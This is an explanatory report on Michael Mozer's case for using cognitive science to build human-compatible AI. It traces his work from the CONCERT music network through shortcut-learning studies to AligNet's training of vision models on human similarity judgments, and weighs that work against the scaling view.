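# Michael C. Mozer's case for cognitive science as a guide to human-compatible AI

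## What Mozer argues and how the argument developed

Michael C. Mozer is a cognitive scientist and neural network researcher who spent three decades at the University of Colorado Boulder and now works at Google DeepMind. Since about 1990 he has argued, alone and with co-authors, that findings about human perception, memory and judgment should shape how engineers build AI systems. One reason is that people adapt to new tasks and goals more flexibly than machines do, which makes the mind a good source of design ideas. Another is compatibility, the hope that machines that encode the world roughly as people do will work better alongside them. The main rival view is scaling, which means improving AI with general learning methods and more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), rather than by building in human knowledge. Supporters of this view expect a large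 enough network to develop any useful features of human cognition without engineers designing them in.

Mozer's training combined psychology and computing from the start. He earned his doctorate in cognitive science at the University of California, San Diego in 1987. His thesis, listed in Academic Tree's *Michael C. Mozer*, applied neural networks to the question of how people perceive several objects at once. He then spent a postdoctoral year in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and moved to Colorado in 1988. In an undated interview from his Colorado years, CU Connections' *Five questions for Michael Mozer*, he recalled how hard it had been to convince colleagues that neural networks deserved study. He also called deep learning a rebranding of the networks of around 1990, and he conceded a good part of the case for scaling when he explained why it later succeeded: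 "With faster computers and bigger data sets, the methods seem to work."

### Representation, inductive bias and connectionism

A representation is the internal pattern by which a person or a network encodes an item. For example, a program can store the musical note middle C as a bare label, which relates it no more closely to the C an octave higher than to any other note. Or the program can store several numbers that describe how the note sounds, so that notes that sound alike get similar codes. Researchers call such a list of numbers an embedding. A computer can calculate how similar two items are by measuring the distance between their embeddings.

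Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the same data equally well. Suppose the data are the numbers 2, 4, 8. A learner biased toward doubling will continue with 16, while one biased toward quadratic formulas will continue with 14, because n² − n + 2 also gives 2, 4 and 8 for the first three terms. Any learner that goes beyond its data needs an inductive bias, and Mozer disagrees with the scaling view largely over whether psychology is a good source of that bias.

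Connectionism is the study of the mind through networks of simple units that learn by adjusting the connections between them. A small network might have one output unit for the letter A and another for B. When an A comes in and the B unit responds more strongly, the learning procedure weakens the connections that favored B and strengthens those that favored A, so nobody has to write a rule for what an A looks like. A connectionist can treat the same network as both a theory of how people read and a machine that reads, which helps explain why Mozer has never treated studying people and building machines as separate jobs. "The two go hand in hand, in my view," he told the interviewer.

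### An early case: the CONCERT network

In 1990 Mozer and Todd Soukup, an engineer at Colorado, built CONCERT, a network for writing tunes. *Connectionist Music Composition Based on Melodic and Stylistic Constraints* describes how it takes in a melody one note at a time and predicts the next. CONCERT is a recurrent network, meaning it carries a summary of the earlier notes forward from step to step. Once the network is trained, a user can give it a few opening notes and feed each prediction back in as the next input, and it then composes on its own.

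CONCERT learned some of its musical knowledge from example melodies, and Mozer and Soukup built in the rest through the encoding of pitch. They based the encoding on work by the psychologist Roger Shepard, who had asked people to judge how similar pairs of pitches sound. Shepard's results suggested a space with five dimensions. One is pitch height, the logarithm of the frequency. Two give a position on the chromatic circle, where neighbors are a half-step apart and every C falls on the same point. The other two give a position on the circle of fifths, where C is next to G. Notes that people hear as related are therefore close together in the space even when their frequencies are far apart. CONCERT spread this code over 13 units so that, in the paper's words, "the representation in the head matches the representation in the network."

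CONCERT also follows Shepard in choosing the next note. He had proposed that similarity falls off exponentially with distance in a person's mental space. CONCERT measures the distance d_i between its prediction and each candidate pitch i, then gives that pitch the probability e^(−d_i) / Σ_j e^(−d_j), so pitches closer to the prediction are more likely to be chosen.

In 1990, Mozer and Soukup made the performance argument and the compatibility argument together when explaining why they supplied CONCERT with an encoding. They acknowledged that a network can in principle discover a good encoding for itself, but replied that the choice of encoding had proved critical in practice, and that the more relevant information a designer builds in, the less the learning procedure has to find. They also argued that a human encoding suited the task because people had composed the melodies CONCERT was to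 predict, and people would judge whether its own melodies were pleasant.

CONCERT did well on simple material. Mozer and Soukup trained it on 28 musical scales in various keys and tested it on nine others, where it predicted 98.4 percent of the notes correctly. A transition table, which lists the probability of each note given the two before it, predicted 26.6 percent. CONCERT's few errors were off by an octave or a half-step, as one might expect from a code that places such notes near each other. In a harder test, Mozer and Soukup interleaved two random walks up and down the C major scale, so that each note depended on the note two places back. CONCERT scored 91.7 percent and the table 67.1 percent. They then trained CONCERT on the melody lines of ten simple minuets and marches by Bach, a total of 1,260 notes. After 3,000 passes it could predict about 95 percent of the pitches in those same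 pieces, but its own compositions lacked global coherence.

The 1990 experiments don't show how much the psychology contributed to CONCERT's performance. CONCERT differs from a transition table in its memory and learning procedure as well as its pitch code, and Mozer and Soukup did not report a version of the network with plain labels for notes. They conceded that in the test on scales the table was "somewhat of a straw man," since a table of absolute pitches cannot carry a pattern into a new key. Mozer returned to the subject in a longer, single-authored journal article, *Neural Network Music Composition by Prediction* (1994), whose subtitle names the benefits of "psychoacoustic constraints" as something to explore.

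### The 2017 workshop

By 2017 neural networks had taken over much of AI, so Mozer no longer had to defend them, and his complaint had changed. With the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake and Angela Yu, he organized a workshop on what AI could still learn from the mind at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the leading machine learning conference. They acknowledged in the official abstract, *Cognitively Informed Artificial Intelligence*, that brains had inspired the first artificial neural networks and that computer vision owed something to the mammalian visual cortex. But they wrote that, beyond these well-known examples, cognitive science and neuroscience had "fallen short" of their potential influence. They added that AI used terms like memory and attention for mechanisms that only superficially resembled the biological ones.

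Lake had recently made a related case with Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017). They argued that people learn from much less experience than deep networks because they bring to each new problem an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, causal models of how things work, and a habit of assembling new concepts from old ones. The workshop's first topic, learning and development, covered many of the same ideas. The second was memory, where the organizers pointed out that forgetting helps an agent in a changing environment discard what no longer applies. The third was attention and decision making, which people use to reconfigure themselves for the task at hand.

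Lake, Mozer and Yu's central claim was that the structures and mechanisms of the mind and brain could provide the strong inductive bias that machines need for human-like performance. They added, "We conjecture that this inductive bias will become more important" as researchers move from narrow tasks such as speech recognition toward general intelligence, which demands quick changes of goal. They gave no derivation, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A speech recognizer can train on a vast number of recordings of the speech it has to recognize. A general system will keep meeting situations for which it has few examples or none, so it has to rely more on its inductive bias. The obvious objection is that training on enough varied data might instill that bias without any help from psychologists, and developments since 2017 have severely tested the conjecture on this point.

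The organizers picked contributed papers by how deeply cognitive principles informed a system and by the system's "performance advantage" over standard methods. This was a sensible way to get the attention of a machine learning audience, which cares about results. Systems without that advantage had little chance of getting in, though, so the program could show that cognitively informed systems sometimes outperform standard methods but not how often.

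The long-term aims in the abstract went somewhat beyond performance. They included machine learning methods that better predict human behavior, and a field of "cognitive computing" that would improve natural and artificial cognition together. But researchers who wanted a place on the program only had to show that borrowing from the mind made a machine better at its task, not that it made the machine easier to live with.

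### From performance toward people

In a November 2018 research statement, Mozer used another name for this work, human-centric AI. He defined it as AI that mimics and enhances human abilities, anticipates people's needs and acts in coordination with them. The first part of that definition would have fit the workshop. Anticipation and coordination concern how a system interacts with people, and a system can be bad at both and still do well on an ordinary accuracy test.

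Mozer also argued in the statement that psychology in particular should be the source, because psychological theory offers a perspective between computational theory and neuroscience. Forgetting illustrates the difference. A computational theorist asks how long a fact is likely to stay useful, and so how long an ideal memory should keep it. A neuroscientist studies what happens at the synapses. A psychologist measures how much people retain after an hour, a week or a year, which produces a curve precise enough to program without simulating brain tissue.

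The statement paired two aims, to improve AI with psychology and to improve people with AI. This pairing predated the new name. On his University of Colorado Boulder faculty page, *Mike Mozer*, he describes "two complementary threads," cognitively informed machine learning and what he calls human optimization, meaning software that helps people learn, remember and make decisions. Computer models of human cognition connect the two, because a model that predicts what a student will forget can guide a tutoring program and also suggest a design for a machine's memory. He had applied models in both ways. In the university's *Research and Teaching Interests*, he mentions recurrent networks modeled on properties of human long-term memory, and in the CU Connections interview he described a trial with about 300 middle-school students of Spanish. Software adapted their review schedule, and a month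 after the semester ended they retained nearly 17 percent more than they did under a typical schedule that took the same time.

The texts place the change of emphasis between December 2017 and November 2018, but they support only a modest change. Mozer wrote the workshop text with two other people for a conference audience, while the research statement was his own account of his program, which may explain some of the difference. His concern for people was also older than either text. It was one of the reasons for CONCERT's pitch code, and in the 1990s he had equipped his own house to learn his habits and adjust the heating and lights to suit him. The 2018 definition made compatibility part of what the AI was supposed to be, where before it had been a feature of particular projects. When he joined Google Brain soon afterwards, his interest in "human-centric artificial intelligence" still covered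 both methods that borrow from human cognition and tools that help people think.

Mozer's first-person statements become scarcer after 2018. A limited search found no talks, interviews or panels since 2022, and so no first-person statements from those years on scaling, trust, communication or AI risk. He does not discuss AI risk or regulation in the Colorado interview or on the two Colorado pages. This report therefore reconstructs the argument that human-like systems are easier to predict, trust and communicate with from papers he co-authored, and it is safer to attribute that argument to him and his co-authors together than to him alone.

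Two of the joint papers take somewhat different directions. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) adjusted vision models to fit human judgments of similarity and recommended the result as "both more consistent with human cognitive judgments and more practically useful," which gives the two strands equal weight. Mozer is one of the paper's nine authors, but its list of contributions has no entry for him.

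The more recent paper, *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026), returns to performance. It starts from the idea that a person following a story keeps a running picture of the situation and revises it with each new piece of information. In symbols, s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where the current state s_t depends on the previous state s_{t−1} and the new input x_t. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, handles this awkwardly. Activity flows only upward through its stack of layers, so each updated state has to sit in a higher layer than the state it was computed from. A long enough chain of updates runs out of layers. Well before that, the lower layers can't use conclusions reached in higher layers when they process the next words.

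Mozer and colleagues give the example of a man named Fred, who takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave advice on footwear for a river bank, but when the user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, it said this was highly likely. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes answered correctly and that newer, stronger models make the mistake much less often, but they maintain that the mistake still exposes a limit of the design.

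Current systems get around the limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, which returns a conclusion from the deepest layer to the shallowest as new input. Mozer and colleagues call this a "cop out" when the inference is one that people make automatically. They observe that people normally talk themselves through a calculus problem but don't have to keep reminding themselves how two characters in a novel are related. They would rather feed activity from deep layers back to shallow ones, as recurrent networks do. Training must then proceed step by step, which loses much of the parallel processing that makes transformers efficient to train. They survey existing designs and suggest directions for research, but they report no experiment of their own comparing a more human-like design with a standard one.

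They also give a good example in their opponents' favor. Suppose a network must decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person would go along the string and keep a running tally of odd or even. A transformer can get the right answer in a way few people would, by combining the digits into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. This takes only ten layers for a string of 1,024 digits.

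The 2026 proposal is also in tension with the compatibility strand. Written-out reasoning is wasteful by the standard of human thought, but people can read it, while activity that circulates inside a network is much harder to follow. A design that resembles the mind more closely can therefore be harder for its users to understand. Mozer and colleagues weigh efficiency and expressive power but do not discuss this drawback.

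## Human biases in network design and the case for scale

The 2026 proposal to feed activity back through a transformer is based on a claim Mozer has defended since CONCERT, that a network works better when its designers copy something from the mind. The best-known argument against that claim is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are ultimately the most effective, "and by a large margin."

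### The case for scale

Researchers usually plan as if their computing power were fixed. On that assumption, human knowledge is one of the few things that can improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. A method that improves with more computation then overtakes one that depends on its designers' insight. Sutton cites chess, where massive, deep search defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode what people understand about the game. He tells similar stories about Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

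Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge helps in the short term, but he argues that the gains level off and that the knowledge can later hinder progress. To meet this objection, Mozer has to show that a human-inspired network beats a standard one of the same size and keeps its advantage when both get more data and computation.

The record since 2019 mostly favors Sutton. The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the programming tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human programmer needs. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, that length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. As of late 2026, the strongest models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration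 on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Psychologists did not design the memory or attention of any of these systems.

Better software has also contributed to this progress by letting developers reach the same capability with less training computation. Epoch AI estimates how much software and computation have each contributed by combining capability trends with data on training computation.

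Good ideas therefore matter too, but a gain in software could come from a better optimizer or a cleaner data set rather than from psychology.

Image recognition offers a rough test of where the gains came from. In an MIT lecture, *Aligning deep networks with human vision will require novel neural architectures*, Thomas Serre (2025) described how his students at Brown University revived HMAX, an early network modeled on the brain's visual pathway, and tested it on ImageNet, a benchmark that requires sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. With modern training but its original narrow design, HMAX got about 40 percent right. More input filters brought it to about 65 percent, roughly level with AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the deep learning boom. Other tricks engineers had accumulated over the years took it to about 75 percent. The brain-inspired design was there from the start,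 so it can't account for the 35-point gain.

### Two attempts to build in human biases

Mozer had already encountered the problem in his own work. *Discrete-Event Continuous-Time Recurrent Nets* (Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey, October 2017), which appeared two months before the workshop on cognitively informed AI, describes a network whose memory fades at several speeds. People need to remember a phone number for a few seconds, a shopping list until they reach the store, and a colleague's name through a year's sabbatical. A network that processes events such as purchases or phone calls might also benefit from memories with different lifetimes.

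Mozer and colleagues started from the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a standard recurrent network. Each unit updates its memory by the rule h_k = (1 − s_k)h_{k−1} + s_k q_k, where h is the memory, q is the new information, and s, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old memory that is replaced. The rule does not depend on how much time has passed between events. Their continuous-time version, the CT-GRU, gives each unit between four and nine memory traces. Over an interval Δt, trace i shrinks by a factor of e^(−Δt/τ_i), so traces with a larger τ last longer. The network learns from context which traces should hold a new item. They compared it with an ordinary GRU that received the time intervals as extra inputs, with no built-in assumption about how to use them.

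On eleven data sets, six artificial and five natural, the two designs performed essentially identically and made almost exactly the same errors. On one artificial task, which required the network to remember a symbol for 1, 10 or 100 units of time, the GRU scored 98.8 percent and the CT-GRU 98.7 percent. Mozer and colleagues had hoped the built-in decay would at least help with smaller data sets, but it did not. Dozens of related designs also failed to beat generic networks. "Despite a concerted, year-long effort, we found no support for this hypothesis," they wrote.

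The natural data sets were a weak test. One, a log of pages people visited on the MSNBC website, had no time stamps. On the others, which included records of students practicing Spanish and Japanese vocabulary, removing the time intervals barely worsened the GRU's performance, so neither design had much timing information to exploit. The artificial data sets were a stronger test. Mozer and colleagues had built them to favor a network like theirs, and timing mattered, since the GRU did worse without the intervals and the CT-GRU did worse without the decay. The GRU still learned to handle time as well as the network designed for it, with only 10,000 training examples per task.

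Later models also used adjustable decay. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) cites the paper alongside work such as Mamba, a successful sequence model whose memory also fades at rates that depend on the input. But Mamba's designers built on the mathematics of dynamical systems, not on research into human forgetting.

A second attempt, *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey, 2018), was more successful. It started from the way people reduce a messy world to categories. For example, a chair is something to sit on, whether it is wood or metal. Categories also make communication more reliable, because a speaker who keeps to familiar forms is easier to understand. Mozer and colleagues argued that the same should hold for communication between regions of a brain or layers of a network. Mozer had published on the computational uses of consciousness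 as early as 1994, and the paper mentions related ideas, but its argument is based on categories and language and does not require a theory of consciousness.

The method targets the hidden state, the summary that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next, in which small errors can grow. At each step, the hidden state passes through an attractor network, which repeatedly applies the rule a_k = f(W a_{k−1} + c), where c comes from the noisy state, W holds the learned connections and f keeps the values within bounds. Repeating the rule turns many slightly different noisy states into the same clean one. Mozer and colleagues trained the attractor network by adding random noise to hidden states that the recurrent network had produced during training and having the attractor network recover the originals. The clean states therefore come from the recurrent network's training on the task,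 and nobody has to supply a list of human categories.

They compared this network with a plain recurrent one and with one that had the same attractor connections but no training in noise removal. The second comparison separates the effect of the denoising from that of the extra processing. In one test, the networks had to decide whether a string of ten 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s. After training on 256 of the 1,024 possible strings, the denoising network did best on the other 768. On a test of whether strings of letters were symmetrical, it made up to 70 percent fewer errors than either of the other networks. It also did best on an artificial grammar with between 50 and 800 training examples, and it was clearly better at labeling parts of speech in real sentences when the training set was small.

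Cleaning up the network's hidden state did not help when the task was to decide whether 1s outnumbered 0s in long, unfamiliar strings. That task needs a fairly exact count, and Mozer and colleagues had worried that the cleanup might merge counts that the network should keep apart.

This is the best support for the 2017 conjecture among Mozer's experiments, because a principle taken from human thought improved generalization from few examples. But the problems were small and the networks tiny by current standards. Sutton would also expect built-in structure to help most when data are scarce, and the experiments don't show whether the advantage would last with much more data.

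### Biases that emerge from training

A network can acquire a human-like bias without anyone building it in. People tend to see a complete figure even when parts of its outline are missing, which is known as closure. The Gestalt psychologists of the early twentieth century treated such tendencies as innate laws of perception. In *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019), Kim, Reif and colleagues, including Mozer, asked whether a network could learn closure from ordinary photographs.

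The researchers used Inception, a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and showed it complete triangles (c), three corners aligned to suggest a triangle (a), and three corners rotated out of alignment (d). They measured closure as C = s(f(a), f(c)) − s(f(d), f(c)), where f gives the embedding of an image and s the cosine similarity between two embeddings. C is positive when the network encodes the aligned corners as more like a triangle than the misaligned ones. To rule out pixel overlap as an explanation, they compared figures that differed in position and orientation.

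C was positive and grew as the visible parts of the edges got longer, much as closure does in people. The full effect required training on natural images. The same design showed a weak effect before any training, and none after training on random noise or on photographs with shuffled pixels.

So was some of the built-in structure. Inception is a convolutional network, in which each unit in the early layers responds to a small patch of the image and units in different places detect the same patterns. This layout borrows from the mammalian visual system. When Kim and colleagues trained a small network without this layout to the same accuracy as a small convolutional one, only the convolutional network showed closure. Engineers had supplied the structure that let the Gestalt law develop, though they didn't have to program the law itself. Kim and colleagues suggested that a sophisticated architecture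 together with larger models might produce more such effects, which puts Mozer, a co-author, fairly close to the scaling view.

Other researchers have reached different conclusions about closure. Nicholas Baker and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks of this kind do not perceive illusory contours. Kim and colleagues called that conclusion too strong but conceded that their own model would probably fail Baker's test, which people pass. *Finding Closure* (2024) cites later work that reports "mixed evidence" for Gestalt grouping in deep networks.

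Training can also produce biases that most people would not want in a machine. Suppose a network must sort photographs into land birds and waterbirds. The bird's shape indicates the right answer in 95 of 100 photographs, and the background, forest or water, does so in 90. Shape is the more predictive feature, so an ideal learner would rely mainly on it. But the background is more available, because it fills most of the picture and is easy to extract. A network that relies on the background will do well on most photographs but will misclassify a duck in the woods.

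In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mozer and two colleagues (2023) varied a feature's predictiveness and availability separately. They generated artificial data with a core feature that was right 90 percent of the time and a less predictive shortcut feature, which they made more available by amplifying its signal. They measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would. When the shortcut was right 85 percent of the time but 64 times stronger, the networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, were nearly free of the bias. The researchers also showed mathematically that, in a simplified two-layer network, a common nonlinear unit biases the network toward the more available of two equally predictive features.

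The effect also appeared with photographs. A standard image network trained to recognize birds relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. When the researchers shrank the background or removed its color, the network recognized more of the birds that appeared in the wrong setting.

These findings support Mozer's side in one respect, because they show that generic networks have strong biases of their own and that adding layers can make a bias worse. But Hermann and colleagues measured the bias against a statistical ideal rather than against people, and they did not test a human-inspired remedy. Copying people might not fix the problem. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, noted related problems in comparative psychology and education, and suggested that shortcuts may be common to biological and artificial learners.

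### Do better models become more human-like?

If scale reliably made networks more human-like, designers would have less reason to borrow from psychology. Scale has made them more human-like in one respect, which is how they classify objects. People rely mainly on shape, while older image networks relied heavily on texture. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues tested a very large model on pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The model chose the shape in 87 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for people and 20 to 30 percent for typical earlier models.

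Serre's research suggests the opposite. His group created an online game in which players mark the parts of a picture that would help someone else recognize it. In the first version, about 12,000 players produced half a million maps of what people find informative. The group then computed which pixels most affected each network's answer and correlated the results with the human maps. For years, more accurate networks also matched the human maps better. That trend has reversed among the most accurate recent networks, which Serre described as often relying on scattered parts of the background.

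His group saw a similar reversal when it compared networks with the brain. It used tools from Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks based on recordings from primate brains, to test how well networks predicted activity in a region of the monkey brain that responds to objects. The most accurate networks had become worse predictors.

Something similar has happened with reading. People slow down at unexpected words, so researchers try to predict reading times from a word's surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability that a language model assigned to the word in advance. Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen argued in *To Model Human Linguistic Prediction, Make LLMs Less Superhuman* (2025) that models have become worse at predicting reading times as they have become better at predicting text. The models assign high probabilities to many words that slow people down. Oh and Linzen attributed this mainly to the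 models' superior memory, both for facts and phrases from training and for the exact wording of the preceding text.

These results are compatible, because a model can name objects by their shape, as people do, and still use pixels that people ignore. More data and computation seem to bring models closer to people where human habits suit the task, as with shape, but they provide no incentive to imitate human limits, such as readers' poor memory for exact wording. This is a problem for anyone who wants a model of human vision or reading, but it weakens the argument that AI must resemble people to be capable. Serre's own group estimated that about 4 percent of 367 sampled image networks now exceed human accuracy on ImageNet.

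The group also tried to reverse the trend by penalizing networks during training when the pixels they relied on differed from the human maps. The networks then matched people much better, and their accuracy generally rose slightly. Because the method worked on every architecture they tried, Serre attributed the mismatch mostly to training data and objectives. That conclusion fits a little awkwardly with a research program that looks to the mind for new architectures, although Serre still doubts that transformers are the final design.

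### Cognitive science as a way to study models

Andrew Lampinen, an AI researcher with a background in cognitive science, takes a position between Mozer's 2017 view and Sutton's. In Infinite Faculty's *How cognitive science can contribute to AI*, he argues that cognitive science helps AI mainly by showing researchers how to study what they have built. He finds attempts to copy the brain's architecture less useful than the skills psychologists develop, such as designing controlled experiments and ruling out alternative explanations. Tom Griffiths, a Princeton psychologist and computer scientist, says in Princeton AI Lab's *Using Tools of Cognitive Science to Decipher Modern Artificial Intelligence* that his field has spent 70 years "trying to make sense of a complex system based just on its behavior."

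Lampinen's best example is in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Researchers had previously designed the training of smaller systems to produce this ability, so they were surprised when it appeared in models trained on ordinary text. Stephanie Chan, a colleague of Lampinen's with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, suspected that two known properties of language were responsible. Most words are rare, and a word that has appeared once in a document is likely to appear there again. Rare words are hard to memorize, and the repetition rewards a model for learning from what it has just seen. Chan trained models on artificial data in which she could adjust each property and found that the two together were enough to produce the ability.

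Mozer's later experiments fit this view well. The closure study used stimuli and controls that are standard in perception research, and the shortcut study separated two causes that earlier work had mixed together. Both produced clearer findings than the effort to build in a fading memory. A weakness of the approach, which Lampinen raises in Infinite Faculty's *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, is that systems trained on large amounts of rich data learn different and better features than those trained in simple settings. A finding from a small, simple experiment may therefore not hold for a frontier model.

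### How the 2017 conjecture has fared

The conjecture has fared badly as a forecast of how engineers would design more general systems. In-context learning is a good example of the flexibility that Lake, Mozer and Yu had in mind, and it came from general training on human text. Transformers have also replaced convolution, the most successful bias with roots in biology, in much of computer vision.

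The conjecture remains open, partly because nobody has run the decisive test, which would train two frontier models on the same budget, one with a human-inspired design and one without. It is most plausible where data are scarce, though even there Mozer's own results are mixed, with a clear gain from denoising and none from built-in decay. Human biases may also have entered today's models through their training data, a route the organizers did not emphasize. People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, so the models can absorb habits of human thought without a psychologist specifying them. If so, researchers who want more human-like systems may do better to change what a network learns from, as Serre's group did with its maps, than to change its architecture.

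## Training vision models on human similarity judgments

Like Serre's group, Mozer and his co-authors have changed what networks learn from. They used people's judgments about which pictures are alike. In a 2020 workshop paper, *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Maria Attarian, Brett Roads and Mozer transformed a network's embeddings to better predict those judgments.

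The goal of such work is to increase representational alignment, the degree to which two systems, such as a person and a network, treat the same items as similar or different. This differs from value alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what people want or ought to want. A network could group pictures exactly as people do and still pursue goals that nobody wants.

The main test of the idea is AligNet, which Muttenthaler and eight colleagues, including Mozer and Lampinen, published in *Nature* in 2025. It changes a network's training but not its architecture.

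### From similarities to choices

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two. This amounts to deciding which two are most alike, so a network's embeddings also imply an answer. Researchers compute the similarity of each of the three pairs as a dot product, multiplying the matching numbers in the two embeddings and adding up the products. The picture outside the most similar pair is the odd one out.

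People often disagree about a triplet, so a single answer is less useful than a set of probabilities. A function known as the softmax supplies them. If S_ij is the similarity of pictures i and j, then

P(k is the odd one out) = e^(S_ij) / (e^(S_ij) + e^(S_ik) + e^(S_jk)).

Suppose the pictures show a penguin, a sparrow and a snowman. A network might give the two birds a similarity of 2, the penguin and the snowman 1, and the sparrow and the snowman 0. The exponentials of these similarities are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a probability of 0.67 that the snowman is the odd one out, 0.24 that the sparrow is, and 0.09 that the penguin is.

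### How AligNet works

Human judgments are expensive to collect. Muttenthaler and colleagues started from THINGS, a data set with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by 12,340 people, but covering only 1,854 pictures, one for each kind of object. When they trained existing networks further on THINGS alone, the networks overfitted and almost always became worse at learning ImageNet categories from single examples. The researchers therefore trained one network to imitate people's choices and used it to label a much larger set of pictures for training the others.

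This teacher is a version of SigLIP, a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) that learned from pictures paired with text. The researchers left the network unchanged and fitted an affine map, x′ = Wx + b, which can stretch, rotate and shift the whole embedding space. They trained the map to reproduce a statistical model's estimates of how likely people were to make each choice in a triplet, rather than people's raw choices, so the teacher learned where people are unsure as well as what they usually pick. A penalty kept W close to a uniform rescaling so that pictures near each other in the original space would stay near each other.

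The map raised the teacher's agreement with people on THINGS from 44.2 to 61.7 percent. Random guessing would score 33.3 percent. The noise ceiling, the highest score a model can be expected to reach given how much people disagree, is 66.7 percent.

Next, the researchers used the teacher's adjusted embeddings to sort the 1.28 million ImageNet training pictures into clusters. They generated ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher then assigned three probabilities to each triplet. Triplets drawn entirely at random worked much worse.

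Finally, they trained the other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If p is the teacher's probability for a pair and q the student's, training minimizes

L = (1/B) Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the three pairs in each of the B triplets in a batch. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. If the teacher gives the probabilities from the penguin example and the student gives one third to each pair, the triplet contributes about 0.27 to the sum. The second term penalizes the student's weights θ for drifting from their original values θ*, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

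The student network needs what it learned in pretraining, which the penalty protects. When given one labeled example per category, a network trained from scratch on AligNet's triplets identified only about 27 percent of ImageNet pictures, while a SigLIP network of the same size with ordinary pretraining identified 56 percent. AligNet therefore supplements large-scale training with human judgments rather than replacing it.

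### Agreement with people

Earlier collections of similarity judgments did not separate levels of abstraction. *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024), on which Mozer is the last author, described a data set that does. The AligNet paper uses a slightly larger set, Levels, with 473 participants. Each participant judged 330 triplets, and five people saw each triplet. Coarse-grained triplets show three different kinds of thing, such as a lizard, a violin and a strawberry. Fine-grained triplets show three examples of one kind, and class-boundary triplets show two of one kind and one of another.

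The table shows the preprint's figures for the percentage of triplets on which each network agreed with the majority of people, before and after AligNet training. The three ViT networks, listed from smallest to largest, had learned to classify ImageNet pictures. CapPa had learned to write captions, and the two DINO networks had learned from unlabeled pictures. The SigLIP network in the table is a smaller model from the same family as the teacher.

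| Network | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 → 67.1 | 51.3 → 58.9 | 92.2 → 93.8 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 → 67.7 | 46.0 → 60.0 | 88.7 → 94.0 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 → 65.7 | 62.9 → 62.9 | 90.1 → 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| SigLIP | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
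| Gemini 2.0 Flash (no AligNet training) | 55.0 | 58.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (no AligNet training) | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| Noise ceiling (agreement between people) | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Most of the networks could already distinguish kinds of objects, which is what ordinary training rewards, but they were much worse at representing the broad relations between kinds. The original ViT-B, for example, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits that shared their color, texture or background. This mistake is related to the shortcuts that Hermann and Mozer studied. After AligNet training, the model placed lizards closer to other animals.

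All seven networks ended up above the noise ceiling on coarse-grained and class-boundary triplets. This was possible because the researchers calculated the ceiling by comparing each person with the majority of the other four, but compared each network with the majority of all five. Suppose four people pick the canoe and one picks the dog. The four agree with the majority of the others and the fifth does not, so agreement between people is 80 percent. A network that picks the canoe scores 100 percent. The published ceiling is therefore the score of a typical member of the group, and the networks had become better than that member at predicting the group's answer.

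AligNet also made the networks uncertain about roughly the same triplets that people were slow to answer. Muttenthaler and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty by the entropy of its three probabilities, which is highest when all three are equal, and correlated it with people's response times. On coarse-grained triplets, the correlations were between −0.01 and 0.18 before training. They rose to between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards according to the main text, but to close to 0.4 according to the supplement. Even the lower figure is above 0.33, the correlation between people's own disagreement about these triplets and their response times.

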